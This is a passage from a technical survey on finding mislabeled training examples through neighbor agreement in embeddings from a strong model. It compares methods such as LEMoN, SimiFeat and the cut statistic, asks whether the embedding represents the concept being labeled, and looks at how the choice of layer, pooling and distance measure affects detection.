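| Flickr30k captions | 94.8 | 69.9 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 63.1 |
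| MSCOCO captions | 93.8 | 76.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 | 71.5 |
| Film posters and plots | 85.1 | 53.7 | 84.3 | 86.0 | 54.0 |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 64.1 | 57.7 | 66.3 | 70.4 | 61.8 |

On class labels, tuned LEMoN matched or beat every other method that needs no classifier training. It also beat the trained detectors on miniImageNet and Stanford Cars, but lost to them narrowly on the two CIFAR sets. On captions, it ranked first among methods without clean training captions in three of four cases.

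The neighbors provide most of the signal on CIFAR but very little on captions, where the fit between image and text provides nearly all of it. The fixed version of LEMoN, which gives the neighbors a lot of weight, did slightly worse than image–text fit on three of the four caption sets. Zhang and colleagues found that 100 to 500 examples with known errors were enough to tune LEMoN so that it matched or beat image–text fit on all four. The neighbors probably add little on captions because similar photos can have very different correct captions, which makes distance between captions a much noisier measure of disagreement than a mismatch between class labels.

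The X-ray results again depended mostly on the embedding. Tuned LEMoN scored 70.4 with a general biomedical model and 88.5 with CheXzero, a model pretrained on the correct pairs from the same collection.

### Artificial and human errors

Zhang and colleagues tested symmetric, asymmetric and human errors all at a noise rate of about 40%, so the error types are easier to compare than in SimiFeat's original tests. On CIFAR-100, a plain agreement score ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one 97% of the time with symmetric errors, 87% with human errors and 63% with asymmetric errors. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 99%, 98% and 85%, in the same order.

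Asymmetric errors were the hardest because all the wrong labels in a class name the same other class. In a neighborhood where every example truly belongs to one class, at 40% noise, the true class is the most common of 11 labels only 75% of the time, compared with about 99% if the errors are spread over nine other classes.

The result is very sensitive to the noise rate. The binomial formula predicts that SimiFeat's vote, in pure neighborhoods with independent errors of this kind, will have an F1 of 0.87 at 30% noise and 0.67 at 40%. On CIFAR-10 with CLIP embeddings, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.89 at 30%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.61 at 40%, only slightly above the 0.57 for flagging every label.

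Human errors were harder to detect than symmetric ones for every method compared, including those that don't use neighbors. Image–text fit, for example, evaluates each photo separately, so errors in neighboring labels can't affect it. On CIFAR-100 it scored 96% on symmetric errors, 95% on asymmetric ones and 81% on human ones. The human errors must therefore be less obvious mismatches. A randomly chosen wrong label may call a whale a lamp, but people tend to choose wrong labels that the photo makes plausible, and CLIP also rates these as plausible.

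The human errors on CIFAR-10 are still a fairly mild case. Three people labeled each photo, with error rates of 17%, 18% and 18%. The version with 40% errors uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three gave one. If the annotators' mistakes were unrelated, 44% of the photos would have at least one wrong label. If all three had mislabeled the same photos, about 18% would. The actual figure of 40% suggests that the annotators mostly mislabeled different photos.

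### Rare classes and unusual examples

A vote can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct label that is unusual for its surroundings. Suppose three favorable reviews say that the kettle leaks but works well as a flowerpot, and the strong model places them among complaints about leaks. With ten neighbors, at most 3 of the 11 labels in each review's vote are favorable, counting its own, so SimiFeat flags all three correct labels. A class with only three members has the same problem even if the embedding groups them perfectly, because the other eight labels must come from other classes.

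Class imbalance is a bigger problem when labels are noisy. Di Salvo and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 5,000 photos and the smallest has 50. At 20% symmetric noise, the smallest class has only 40 correctly labeled photos, and about 111 photos from the largest class are mislabeled as belonging to it. On such data, WANN's accuracy was close to that of the best fixed neighborhood size at every noise level, but the reported accuracy covers all classes together, so it doesn't show accuracy on the smallest ones.

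Overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes. On DermaMNIST with 40% instance-dependent label errors, WANN scored 67.5% and the best linear layer scored 60.6%. About two thirds of the photographs in that collection show ordinary moles, so a program that always answered "mole" would score about as well as WANN while missing every melanoma.

Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors may flag rare concepts, dialect phrases and images of minority groups, and they recommend sending flagged examples to an expert instead of deleting them. They did not measure how often such examples are flagged, but one of their experiments shows how often the strongest flags fall on correct labels. They ran LEMoN on datasets with their original labels and checked the 200 most suspicious examples from each by hand. They found that 10% were mislabeled on CIFAR-10, 21% on CIFAR-100, 26% on MSCOCO and 41% on Flickr30k.

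Of the 200 CIFAR-10 photos LEMoN picked, 20 had wrong labels. A random 200 would contain about one, based on an earlier check that confirmed 54 errors among the 10,000 test photos. LEMoN's selection is therefore a great help to someone rechecking labels, but deleting all 200 photos would remove nine correct examples for every error.

Automatically deleting suspect examples can lower a model's accuracy even when many labels are bad. Zhang and colleagues took 2.9 million image–caption pairs from the web, kept the million rated least suspicious by LEMoN, and trained a new CLIP model on them. Its average accuracy on a set of image tasks was 10.8%, compared with 14.1% for a model trained on all the pairs. The smaller training set may explain much of the drop, but Zhang and colleagues also point out that a model can still learn useful associations between words and images from imprecise captions.

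*Radial-Angular Geometry for Reliable Update Diagnosis in Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) argues that detectors based on high loss or low confidence may confuse difficult correct examples with mislabeled ones, because these signals mainly show that an example is hard to learn.

### Errors that a model would make

None of these tests used labels from a weak model, and the artificial instance-dependent errors are a poor substitute. Zhu and colleagues generated them by multiplying each photo's features by a random matrix, which gives every wrong class a probability, and then drawing a label. The matrix does not reflect how a classifier confuses trucks with cars, and each photo's label is drawn separately, so two nearly identical trucks can easily get different labels. A small model would usually give both the same one. SimiFeat's F1 of 0.91 on these errors is good evidence about scattered mistakes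 but very little evidence about mistakes that similar photos share.

The web photos in miniImageNet and Stanford Cars are a closer match to weak labels, because their wrong labels come largely from image searches that returned the wrong images. A search engine can repeat a mistake across many similar pictures. Image neighbors alone scored 84 and 73 on these sets, compared with 98 and 88 on the two CIFAR sets with human errors. Shared mistakes could be one reason, but so could the difficulty of telling car models apart, and these tests can't separate the two. To separate them, researchers would need to have a small model label a dataset whose true labels are known, then score detection separately for isolated mistakes and for mistakes that the neighbors repeat.

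## Does the strong model need to represent the concept already?

In the tests with known errors, changing the embedding often altered the results more than changing the method. We can measure how much the results depend on the embedding by keeping the labels and their errors fixed and changing only the model that supplies the embeddings.

### One set of errors, several embeddings

Zhu and colleagues did this for the ranking version of SimiFeat, using the same human labeling errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each time. Five of the models in the table are ResNet-34 networks that differ only in their training data. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photos.

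| Embedding model | Clusterability, CIFAR-10 | F1, CIFAR-10 | Clusterability, CIFAR-100 | F1, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, true CIFAR-100 labels | 19% | 0.60 | 89% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 photos without labels | 19% | 0.60 | 22% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet labels | 48% | 0.80 | 16% | 0.77 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 photos without labels | 69% | 0.83 | 3% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-34, true CIFAR-10 labels | 99% | 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.61 |
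| CLIP | 64% | 0.87 | 20% | 0.79 |
| (Flagging everything) | | 0.28 | | 0.57 |

On CIFAR-100, networks of the same design that check the same labels score from 0.93 down to 0.61, which is barely better than flagging every label. The 0.93 is an unrealistic ceiling because that network had trained on the true labels of these same photos and memorized them. Anyone who has those labels can compare them directly with the weak ones.

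A model can be very good for checking one kind of label and nearly useless for another. Nearly all neighborhoods on CIFAR-10 are pure for the network that scored 0.61, though it too had been trained on the true labels there. But training on ten broad classes does not require a network to distinguish maples from oaks, which are separate classes in CIFAR-100. The network trained on the same CIFAR-10 photos without labels kept more of these differences and reached 0.68.

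The strong model doesn't need to have learned the exact classes, though. The ImageNet network and CLIP scored 0.77 and 0.79 without ever training on CIFAR labels.

CLIP scores well despite its clusterability of 20% because the right class only needs more votes than any other class. If each of ten neighbors had an 85% chance of sharing a photo's class, all ten would share it about 20% of the time. With 40% of the labels wrong, about half the neighbors (0.85 × 0.6) would still have the right label, and the other labels would be spread over many classes, so the right class would usually get the most votes. For the same reason, clusterability is a poor guide to which model to choose. The ResNet-34 trained on unlabeled CIFAR-100 photos has purer neighborhoods than CLIP or the ImageNet network, but it finds errors less well than either.

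A little training on the weak labels can also improve an embedding. On the clothing photos, the ImageNet network gave 72.4% accuracy without this training and 73.6% after a brief round of it. But such training brings back some of the circularity that pretrained embeddings avoid, and it would probably make the embedding worse if the weak supervisor's mistakes were easy to learn.

### Swapping the text model

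Lang and colleagues ran similar swaps in their 2022 work on the cut statistic. They measured how accurate the classifier was after training on the selected examples, not how well errors were detected. They changed only the embedding used to compute the cut statistic, and the classifier always started from the same general-purpose BERT.

On a set of biomedical abstracts, the classifier's F1 was 58.2 when it trained on all the weak labels, 59.6 when the examples were selected using BERT embeddings, and 61.1 when the embeddings came from BioBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on biomedical text. BioBERT roughly doubled the gain, to 2.9 points, but that is still small. Results varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between training runs.

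The effect was much larger on the IMDb film reviews. Accuracy was 78.3% without selection, 81.9% with selection by plain BERT, and 87.2% with selection by a BERT already trained on true sentiment labels from another collection, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The concept that the embedding model had learned from the Treebank carried over to the IMDb reviews.

But a BERT that already represents sentiment could also label the reviews itself, so choosing training examples for another classifier may not be the best use of it. A better representation can also help when it is used in the classifier. When Lang and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a related model with more thorough pretraining, and trained it on all the weak labels, it reached 87.0%. Selecting examples with RoBERTa's own embeddings did not improve on that (86.7%).

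### Readable but not close

These swaps show that some embeddings work badly, but not why. The concept may be absent from the embedding, in which case no method can recover it. Or the embedding may contain the concept, but topic or style determines which examples are close. A linear probe can then read the concept accurately while a neighbor vote fails, because the vote works only when the concept also determines which examples are close.

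Statements of fact illustrate the difference. "Lima is the capital of Peru" is true and "Lima is the capital of Chile" is false, but they share a subject and nearly all their words. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first depends on the city, with Lima at 0, Oslo at 10 and Cairo at 20, and the second is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe that uses the second coordinate is always right. But the two Lima statements are only 2 apart, while statements about different cities are at least 10 apart, so each statement's nearest neighbor is the one about the same city with the opposite truth value.

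A check with k = 1 would do worse than chance here. If both Lima statements have correct labels, the labels differ, so the check flags both. If one label is wrong, the labels match, so both pass. Multiplying the second coordinate by 20 would fix this without adding information to the embedding, because statements with the same truth value would then be closest. A linear probe learns how much weight to give each coordinate, whereas a neighbor search uses the coordinates at whatever scale the model gives them.

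Preferences can have the same problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested a method that needs no labels from people. It searches for a set of labels in which a language model can predict each label well from all the others. This is closely related to neighborhood agreement, but it uses the model's own predictions instead of distances. The method matched training on true labels for math solutions and common misconceptions. But it did no better than guessing when the "better" of two poems was always the one containing the word "sun". A language model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word, but the word's presence has little to do with how the model judges poems.

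### Truth in language models

Truth is the best-studied concept of this kind. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters factual and made-up answers from three benchmarks and trained linear probes on the hidden states. The probes' average AUROC, the ranking measure used in the LEMoN results, was 0.952, where chance is 0.5. When the researchers removed a single direction, the line from the average factual embedding to the average made-up one, AUROC fell to 0.499, even though that direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance.

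A rough calculation shows how little such a direction contributes to distance. If the averages of two classes are a distance D apart, the mean squared distance between examples of different classes is D² larger than between examples of the same class. In these data, the averages were about 1.5 standard deviations apart along the truth direction. With 3% of the variance along that direction, a factual and a made-up answer are typically only about 1% farther apart than two answers of the same kind, so a change of topic could easily affect distance more.

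Consistent with this, a probe restricted to the five directions with the most variance had an AUROC of 0.795 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while one restricted to five directions chosen using labels had 0.926. An AUROC of 0.795 is still well above chance, so the high-variance directions carry some information about truth. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a neighbor vote would do much worse than a probe, but they did not run one, so the size of the gap is unknown. A vote over many neighbors could narrow it by adding up many weak signals.

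Some evidence points the other way. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found similarly accurate probes, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 1.000, and also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, which maps points onto a plane so that close neighbors stay together. On TruthfulQA, truthful and false answers formed distinct clusters in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that neighbors there often share a truth value. But the sample had only 400 items, and t-SNE maps can exaggerate separation, so counting the neighbors that share a truth value would give better evidence.

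The wording of the input also affects how much truth governs distance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, measured the share of variance along the truth direction,

R = variance along the truth direction / total variance

for true and false statements on six topics, using LLaMA2-7B-Chat. R averaged 0.07 when the model read only the statement. When the researchers put the statement inside a question about whether it accurately reflects the truth, R rose to 0.15. With equal numbers of true and false statements, these values mean that statements with different truth values are typically at most 8% and 16% farther apart, respectively, than statements with the same one. A similar question also made the truth directions of the six topics more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.46 to 0.79. So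 asking about the concept can make an embedding more suitable for a neighbor check without any training, although most of the variance still comes from other things.

A strong model can also represent a concept for some errors but not for others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that detectors based on hidden states work much better on false answers that have no association with the subject than on associated ones, such as naming the city where someone worked as their birthplace. On a t-SNE map, the unassociated errors stood somewhat apart from the correct answers and the associated errors. If a weak supervisor labels an associated error "true", the error's neighbors may well be correct answers with the same label, and the check would confirm the mistake.

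"Truth" may not be one concept across datasets. In Lee and colleagues' data, the truth directions from different benchmarks were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, while the directions from two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a similarity of 0.85. In a small trial, the direction learned from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers did no better than chance on the model's own answers. A neighbor check that works on one set of answers may therefore fail on another with the same kind of label.

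### Neighbors and probes on the same features

With plenty of data, neighbor votes on DINOv2 image embeddings came within about a point of the best linear layers, so distance between those embeddings reflects class. Direct comparisons on language models are scarcer. *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) compares the two methods on a model's internals in a reasoning task and finds that the neighbor classifier's F1 stays relatively low. That result concerns which information a model retrieves while reasoning, not whether its answers are true.

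A nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an example to the class with the closest average embedding, also relies on raw distance. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares it with other classifiers on Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to a bank, using few labels per class. With embeddings from BGE-large, the nearest centroid was among the best methods. With E5-Mistral, which is built on a much larger language model, the nearest centroid did much worse than the best methods, and a method that reweights directions by how much the embeddings vary along them within classes beat even the linear probe. E5-Mistral evidently represents what customers are asking, but its raw distances reflect this poorly, so a more capable model isn't always better for finding neighbors.

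A probe and a distance-based method can also give different results when there is no gap between classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares linear probes with a clustering method that looks for dense groups separated by sparser regions. A probe can divide the data even where the density is uniform, while clustering needs a gap. Without a gap, a neighbor vote still works in the interior of a class but mixes the classes near the border.

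A probe's accuracy is weaker evidence of a good embedding if the probe is not linear. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes harmful content as linearly separable in Llama 3.1 8B, based on probes with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. But those probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe for this model needs about four thousand. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that a linear probe recovers only what the hidden states already encode linearly, while a deeper probe can compute the answer itself. The scores show that the information is available, but they are little evidence of whether harmful texts are close to one another.

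### Telling the cases apart

Without trusted labels, we can train a linear probe on part of the weak labels and see how well it predicts the rest, then do the same with a neighbor vote. Suppose there are two equally common classes, 80% of the weak labels are right, and the errors are scattered. A perfect classifier would match 80% of the held-out weak labels. If the probe matches 75% and the vote only 55%, a linear probe can probably read the concept from the embedding, but the concept has little effect on which examples are neighbors. If both match about 50%, the embedding may lack the concept, the weak labels may be close to random, or there may be too few of them to train on.

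The probe has to be scored on held-out labels because it has thousands of weights and can fit even random labels. Statements about the same subject should also stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the vote can include each statement's counterpart, as in the Lima example, and its score reflects how the dataset was built.

Another test uses a few invented examples instead of labels. For the kettle reviews, one could embed "The kettle is wonderful", "The kettle is terrible" and "The lamp is wonderful". If the two kettle sentences are closer together than the two favorable ones, and most of twenty such triples give the same result, then distance depends more on the product than on the opinion.

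Pairs like these can also locate the concept. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, takes pairs of statements that differ in little except their truth, subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the main direction of these differences. The subtraction cancels most of what the two statements have in common. Finding this truth axis requires no labels, except to decide which end means "true". The fraction of variance along such an axis would give a rough version of R without a labeled dataset.

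With trusted labels, researchers often measure how far apart the classes are relative to their spread. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses the ratio

(‖mean of true − overall mean‖² + ‖mean of false − overall mean‖²) / (variance within true + variance within false)

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this ratio is low when the concept is readable but contributes little to distance. However, estimating the ratio accurately takes many labels. With 50 true and 50 false examples, chance alone would separate the two averages about as much as truth does in Lee and colleagues' data, so the ratio would be far too high.

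Testing the vote itself is simpler. With 100 trusted labels, we can count how often the majority label among an example's neighbors is right. If it is right 80 times, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a good embedding from a useless one. The share of wrong labels that the check catches is harder to estimate. If 20% of the weak labels are wrong, the sample contains only about 20 of them, and the standard error can be as high as 11 points.

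A sample of about 100 labeled examples could also help choose between embeddings. Lang and colleagues used 100 labeled examples to choose what fraction of the weak labels to keep, and the gain from selection was broadly similar to the gain with validation sets averaging over 2,500 examples. Choosing among three or four embedding models the same way seems no harder.

### When high agreement means little

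Low agreement is at least a warning, but agreement can be high because the weak supervisor relies on a feature that the strong model also represents, even if it is not the intended concept.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the wrong feature can easily dominate. They tested methods for getting labels out of Llama 3.1 8B without true labels for the task. One dataset contained political statements from a fact-checking site, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, the results of all but one type of method still matched political leaning better. On another dataset, when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the results of most methods matched toxicity about as closely or more closely.

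Neighborhoods also form without labels, so an embedding that groups these statements by politics would cause similar trouble. The result of the check then depends on the weak supervisor. If its labels follow factual correctness, with scattered errors, neighbors' labels will agree at close to the chance rate and the problem will be obvious. If it judges statements by their politics, nearly every statement will have the same label as its neighbors, although half the labels are wrong. A probe trained on those labels would also predict held-out labels almost perfectly. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like this can go unnoticed when nobody has true labels.

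A small trusted sample can expose some of these cases. Suppose there are two classes and the weak labels are right with probability a. If errors strike independently and at the same rate everywhere, two neighbors have the same label when both labels are right or both are wrong, provided that the neighbors truly belong to the same class. Expected agreement is then

a² + (1 − a)²

With a = 0.75, the expected agreement is 0.625, and neighbors from different classes would only lower it. If a sample shows that 75% of the weak labels are right but average agreement is 0.95, the errors must be concentrated in one class or in certain neighborhoods, so the odds formula for independent errors doesn't apply.

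If we suspect that a particular feature explains the agreement, we can remove it from the embeddings and compute agreement again. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses this kind of control for a linear probe that predicts, before a model writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. To check that the probe wasn't relying only on length, the study subtracts the part of every coordinate that length predicts linearly. For the kettle reviews, we could subtract the part of each coordinate that the presence of "broke" predicts.

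The result is hard to interpret because reviews that mention something broken are more often unfavorable, and removing the word also removes some of the opinion. A more decisive test is to check examples where the feature and the concept imply different labels. If someone reads twenty favorable reviews that contain "broke" and finds that the weak supervisor labeled eighteen of them "unfavorable", agreement among such reviews is not evidence that their labels are right.

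## Which model, layer and distance to use

A neighbor check with the same strong model can give different results depending on whether it uses the last layer or a middle one, how it combines the vectors for a review's words, and how it measures distance. Few studies test how these choices affect the number of label errors detected, so the best evidence for several of them comes from related tasks.

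### Model family and size

*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tried eight embedding models in CANOLA, a label-cleaning method. CANOLA trains a classifier on the embeddings, using estimated noise rates to allow for wrong labels, and repeatedly moves each label partway toward the classifier's prediction. The labels came from general-purpose models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of labels that were still wrong after cleaning.

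| Aerial photos, 45 classes (35.9% wrong at first) | Still wrong | News articles, 4 topics (19.0% wrong at first) | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21.2 | RoBERTa | 15.8 |
| SigLIP | 22.9 | BERT | 16.3 |
| DINOv3 | 24.0 | BGE-M3 | 16.9 |
| ResNet50 | 33.4 | XLNet | 18.2 |

Only ResNet50, a much older image network, is far behind. The other gaps are small, and each comes from a single dataset. CANOLA also doesn't use a neighbor vote, so these results are only indirect evidence about neighborhoods.

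The study ran a neighbor vote, DOCTA, which gives suspect examples the majority label among their neighbors. On the aerial photos, with CLIP, it lowered the error rate from 35.9% to 33.7%. On the news articles, with BERT, it raised the error rate from 19.0% to 22.1%. A likely cause is that the language model that labeled the articles mislabeled whole groups of similar ones. BERT's distances probably didn't cause the increase, because DOCTA lowered the error rate from 16.0% to 12.8% when the same articles had labels from a different source.

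A method using DINOv2 can outperform one using CLIP on fine-grained classes. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares ways of detecting images that belong to none of the known classes. In a fine-grained test, with the cutoff set to accept 95% of images from known classes, a neighbor method on DINOv2 embeddings wrongly accepted 17% of the other images, while a CLIP-based method wrongly accepted 30%. One plausible reason is that CLIP learned from captions, which rarely mention small visual differences.

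A model's size seems to matter less than its training. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, planted errors in two text datasets and scored each label by how many of the most similar examples in a separate set of 1,000 had the same label. On IMDb film reviews with 10% random errors, detection accuracy was 21% with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, 28% with 3 billion and 30% with 8 billion. Accuracy here appears to be the share of flagged labels that were wrong, so guessing would score 10%. BERT has only about 0.1 billion parameters but reached 73% after finetuning on the noisy labels.

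Finetuning on the labels under inspection can make errors harder to detect, though. On a set of search-result snippets with 10% errors, BERT's detection accuracy fell from 89% when the errors were random to 64% when they were all in a dense cluster of examples. The largest Llama scored 62% and 63%, respectively. The 1,000 comparison examples apparently kept their correct labels, so mislabeled neighbors can't explain BERT's drop. BERT had probably learned the clustered errors and moved those examples toward the wrong class.

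### Layers

Dang and colleagues took Llama's features from just before the output, which may be a poor choice of layer. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested every layer of several language models on 32 embedding tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They argue that this is because the last layer can become too specialized in the pretraining task. These tests measure general embedding quality, not error detection, and comparing the best of many layers with a single final one slightly favors the intermediate layers.

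The rule does not hold for most image models. In DINOv2 and three others, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, whose best layers were also in the middle. AIM learned by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next word.

Skean and colleagues found that some scores computed without labels track a layer's quality. One measures whether the layer places a text close to a copy with typos and far from other texts. Such scores could narrow the choice of layers, but a layer can score well on this one and still group reviews by product instead of opinion.

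In a network finetuned on the weak labels, later layers contain more information about the task but also more of the labeling mistakes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that probes generally did better on later layers and that noisy labels left the first layers almost unchanged. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025), which looks for wrong labels by estimating each training example's influence, found that the middle layers of the language model Mistral were less susceptible to noise.

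Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, work with the last features before the classifier in an image network finetuned on noisy labels. They call these features intermediate, and reduce them before judging any label. The method, ALED, handles two classes at a time:

1. Average each feature over all positions in the image, which leaves a vector of a thousand or more numbers.
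2. Keep only the position along the line between the two classes' average vectors, plus the positions along one or more random directions.
3. Fit a bell curve to each class with a method that relies on the most tightly packed examples, so that mislabeled outliers have little effect.
4. Divide the example's likelihood under the other class's curve by its likelihood under its own. Average the likelihoods over ten fits, and flag the label if the ratio is above 2.

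Suppose only the line between the averages matters, and the curves have width 1 and centers at 0 and 4. If an example at 2.5 has the first class's label, its ratio is e² ≈ 7.4, so ALED flags it. At 2.1 the ratio is only 1.5, so ALED does not flag it, even though the example is slightly closer to the other class's center.

On chest X-rays with 5% planted errors and a pretrained ResNet50, ALED caught 80% of the errors, and 79% of its flags were right. A neighbor-based detector from the software package Cleanlab caught 20% of them, and 78% of its flags were right. The cutoff for flagging a label probably explains much of the gap, since Cleanlab's standard detector often ranked labels about as well as ALED but flagged far fewer. On a set with only 546 training images, ALED caught less than 4% of the errors. Chaudhry and colleagues did not try other layers.

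A neighbor vote could use the same reduced space when a concept can be read from the embeddings but barely affects the distances between them. However, the averages come from the weak labels, so a systematic mistake in those labels would tilt the line.

### One vector for a whole text

A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of one), but a neighbor search needs one vector per text. Models that process text from left to right have access to the whole text only at the last token, so people often use that token's vector. But pretraining shapes this vector for predicting the next token. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) explains that the model compares a text's vector with those of possible next tokens. Training doesn't require similar texts to have vectors that are close together. If a favorable and an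 unfavorable review both break off at "I bought it for my", the same words are likely to follow, so their last-token vectors may be close.

Mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all tokens, reduces the ending's effect on the embedding. But in a left-to-right model, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "A wonderful kettle, if you enjoy cold tea", the vectors for the first three words can't reflect the sarcasm. BERT doesn't have this problem because its vectors depend on the words on both sides.

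Image models also differ in how they reduce an image to a single vector. According to *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize one object among near-identical ones, DINOv2's embedding is the vector of a special summary token, CLIP's is a projection into a space shared with captions, and SigLIP 2's comes from a learned weighting of the image's parts. Averaging DINOv2's patch vectors instead produces a different embedding.

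A prompt can make the next word depend on the concept. If every review ends with "In one word, the reviewer's opinion of this product is", the likely next words are "good" and "bad", so the last-token vector has to contain the opinion. In the earlier LLaMA2 experiment, the question about truthfulness roughly doubled the share of variance along the truth direction.

Another option is a model trained to place matching texts close together. LLM2Vec, for example, lets each of Llama 3's token vectors depend on later words too, then finetunes the model for embedding. Skean and colleagues found that the resulting embeddings change less when the text changes slightly. But the training pairs determine what counts as similar. If those pairs match questions with answers on the same subject, two favorable reviews of different products may still be far apart. BGE-M3, also tuned for embedding, did slightly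 worse than plain BERT in CANOLA.

### Uneven directions and hubs

Embeddings are anisotropic when they spread unevenly, so that all vectors point roughly the same way or a few directions contain most of the variation. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 12 for favorable reviews and 8 for unfavorable ones, and the second is 1 for kettles and −1 for lamps. A favorable kettle review, (12, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with an unfavorable kettle review, (8, 1), but only 0.986 with a favorable lamp review, (12, −1). A neighbor vote based on cosine similarity would therefore draw on reviews of the same product, whether or not they are favorable.

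Subtracting the average vector, (10, 0), from every embedding fixes this. The similarities become −0.6 and 0.6, so the favorable lamp review is now closer. Euclidean distance gives the right order with or without this step, because moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them.

When a few directions dominate the variation, we can divide each direction by its standard deviation. In the earlier example with statements about capitals, this shrinks the gap between Lima and Oslo from 10 to about 1.2 and leaves true and false statements 2 apart, so a statement's nearest neighbor now has the same truth value. In a real embedding, the same step also enlarges hundreds of directions that may be mostly noise. On the bank questions, reweighting directions by how much they vary within classes, rather than overall, worked for E5-Mistral, but this requires labels.

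Vector length can also distort the choice of neighbors, because the dot product favors long vectors. In Dang and colleagues' comparison of models, the dot product never did better than cosine similarity. For the largest Llama on film reviews with 10% random errors, detection accuracy was 18% with the dot product and 30% with cosine similarity.

Hubness means that a few examples, called hubs, appear in very many neighbor lists. The average example appears in k lists, because each list has k places. With k = 10, Nielsen and colleagues count an example as a hub if it appears in at least 100. Hubs arise because distances bunch together in high-dimensional spaces. When the researchers drew 10,000 pairs of random points from a 300-dimensional bell curve, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. With distances this similar, a point slightly closer to the center than the others is slightly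 closer to almost everything. The researchers also found meaningless hubs of this kind when they compared texts by the internal vectors of widely used language models.

If a hub that appears in 500 neighbor lists has the wrong label, the error enters 500 votes, compared with about ten for an ordinary example. Many of those votes concern examples of other classes, since the hub is listed because of its central position and not its content. The cut statistic adds another problem because it links two examples if either lists the other, so a hub has far more links than an ordinary example. With a base rate of one half and equal weights, a hub with 500 links gets a Z of −4.5 when only 60% of the linked examples agree with its label, the same Z as an ordinary example whose 20 neighbors all agree.

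Local scaling, a standard remedy for hubs, divides the squared distance between two examples by the product of their typical distances to their own neighbors. Suppose a hub is 4 away from a review and typically 2 from its own neighbors, while another example is 5 away from the review and typically 5 from its own neighbors. The review's own typical distance divides both values equally, so it can be left out of the comparison. The scaled values are then 16/2 = 8 for the hub and 25/5 = 5 for the other example, which is now closer.

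*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) tested corrections of this kind on neighbor classification and reports that, for one medium-sized model, they reduced the error rate by 7% to 13% on three datasets. Training the embedding model on more data did not remove the hubs. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), which uses embeddings of words for piano performances, found, however, that correction made retrieval worse when retrieval used fewer neighbors than the correction had assumed. Neither study measured label-error detection.

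### Distances that ignore irrelevant changes

Shubham and colleagues compute the cut statistic using distances between representations F(x) instead of distances between inputs. F(x) is the same for every rotated or reordered version of an input. If rotating a vector never changes its label, F(x) can be the vector's length. If the order of its entries doesn't matter, F(x) can be the sorted entries.

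They tested the first case on artificial data with 100 numbers per example and 45% of the labels flipped, keeping the 40% of examples with the lowest Z. Of the kept labels, 60.5% were correct with ordinary distance and 74.3% with distance between lengths. The advantage grew with dimension. In a similar test with 1,000 numbers per example, the figures were 55% and 75%.

For images, F usually has to be learned. On rotated handwritten digits with 60% wrong labels, 86.5% of the kept labels were correct with raw pixels and 90.5% with a representation trained to ignore rotation. Only 53.3% were correct with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar vectors. But on CIFAR-10 photos, 40% of which people had mislabeled, contrastive learning raised the share of kept labels that were correct from 77.3% to 90.5%. Shubham and colleagues suspect that the contrastive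 representation of the digits lost information about the class. A representation of reviews that ignored word order would also lose such information, since "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" would become identical.

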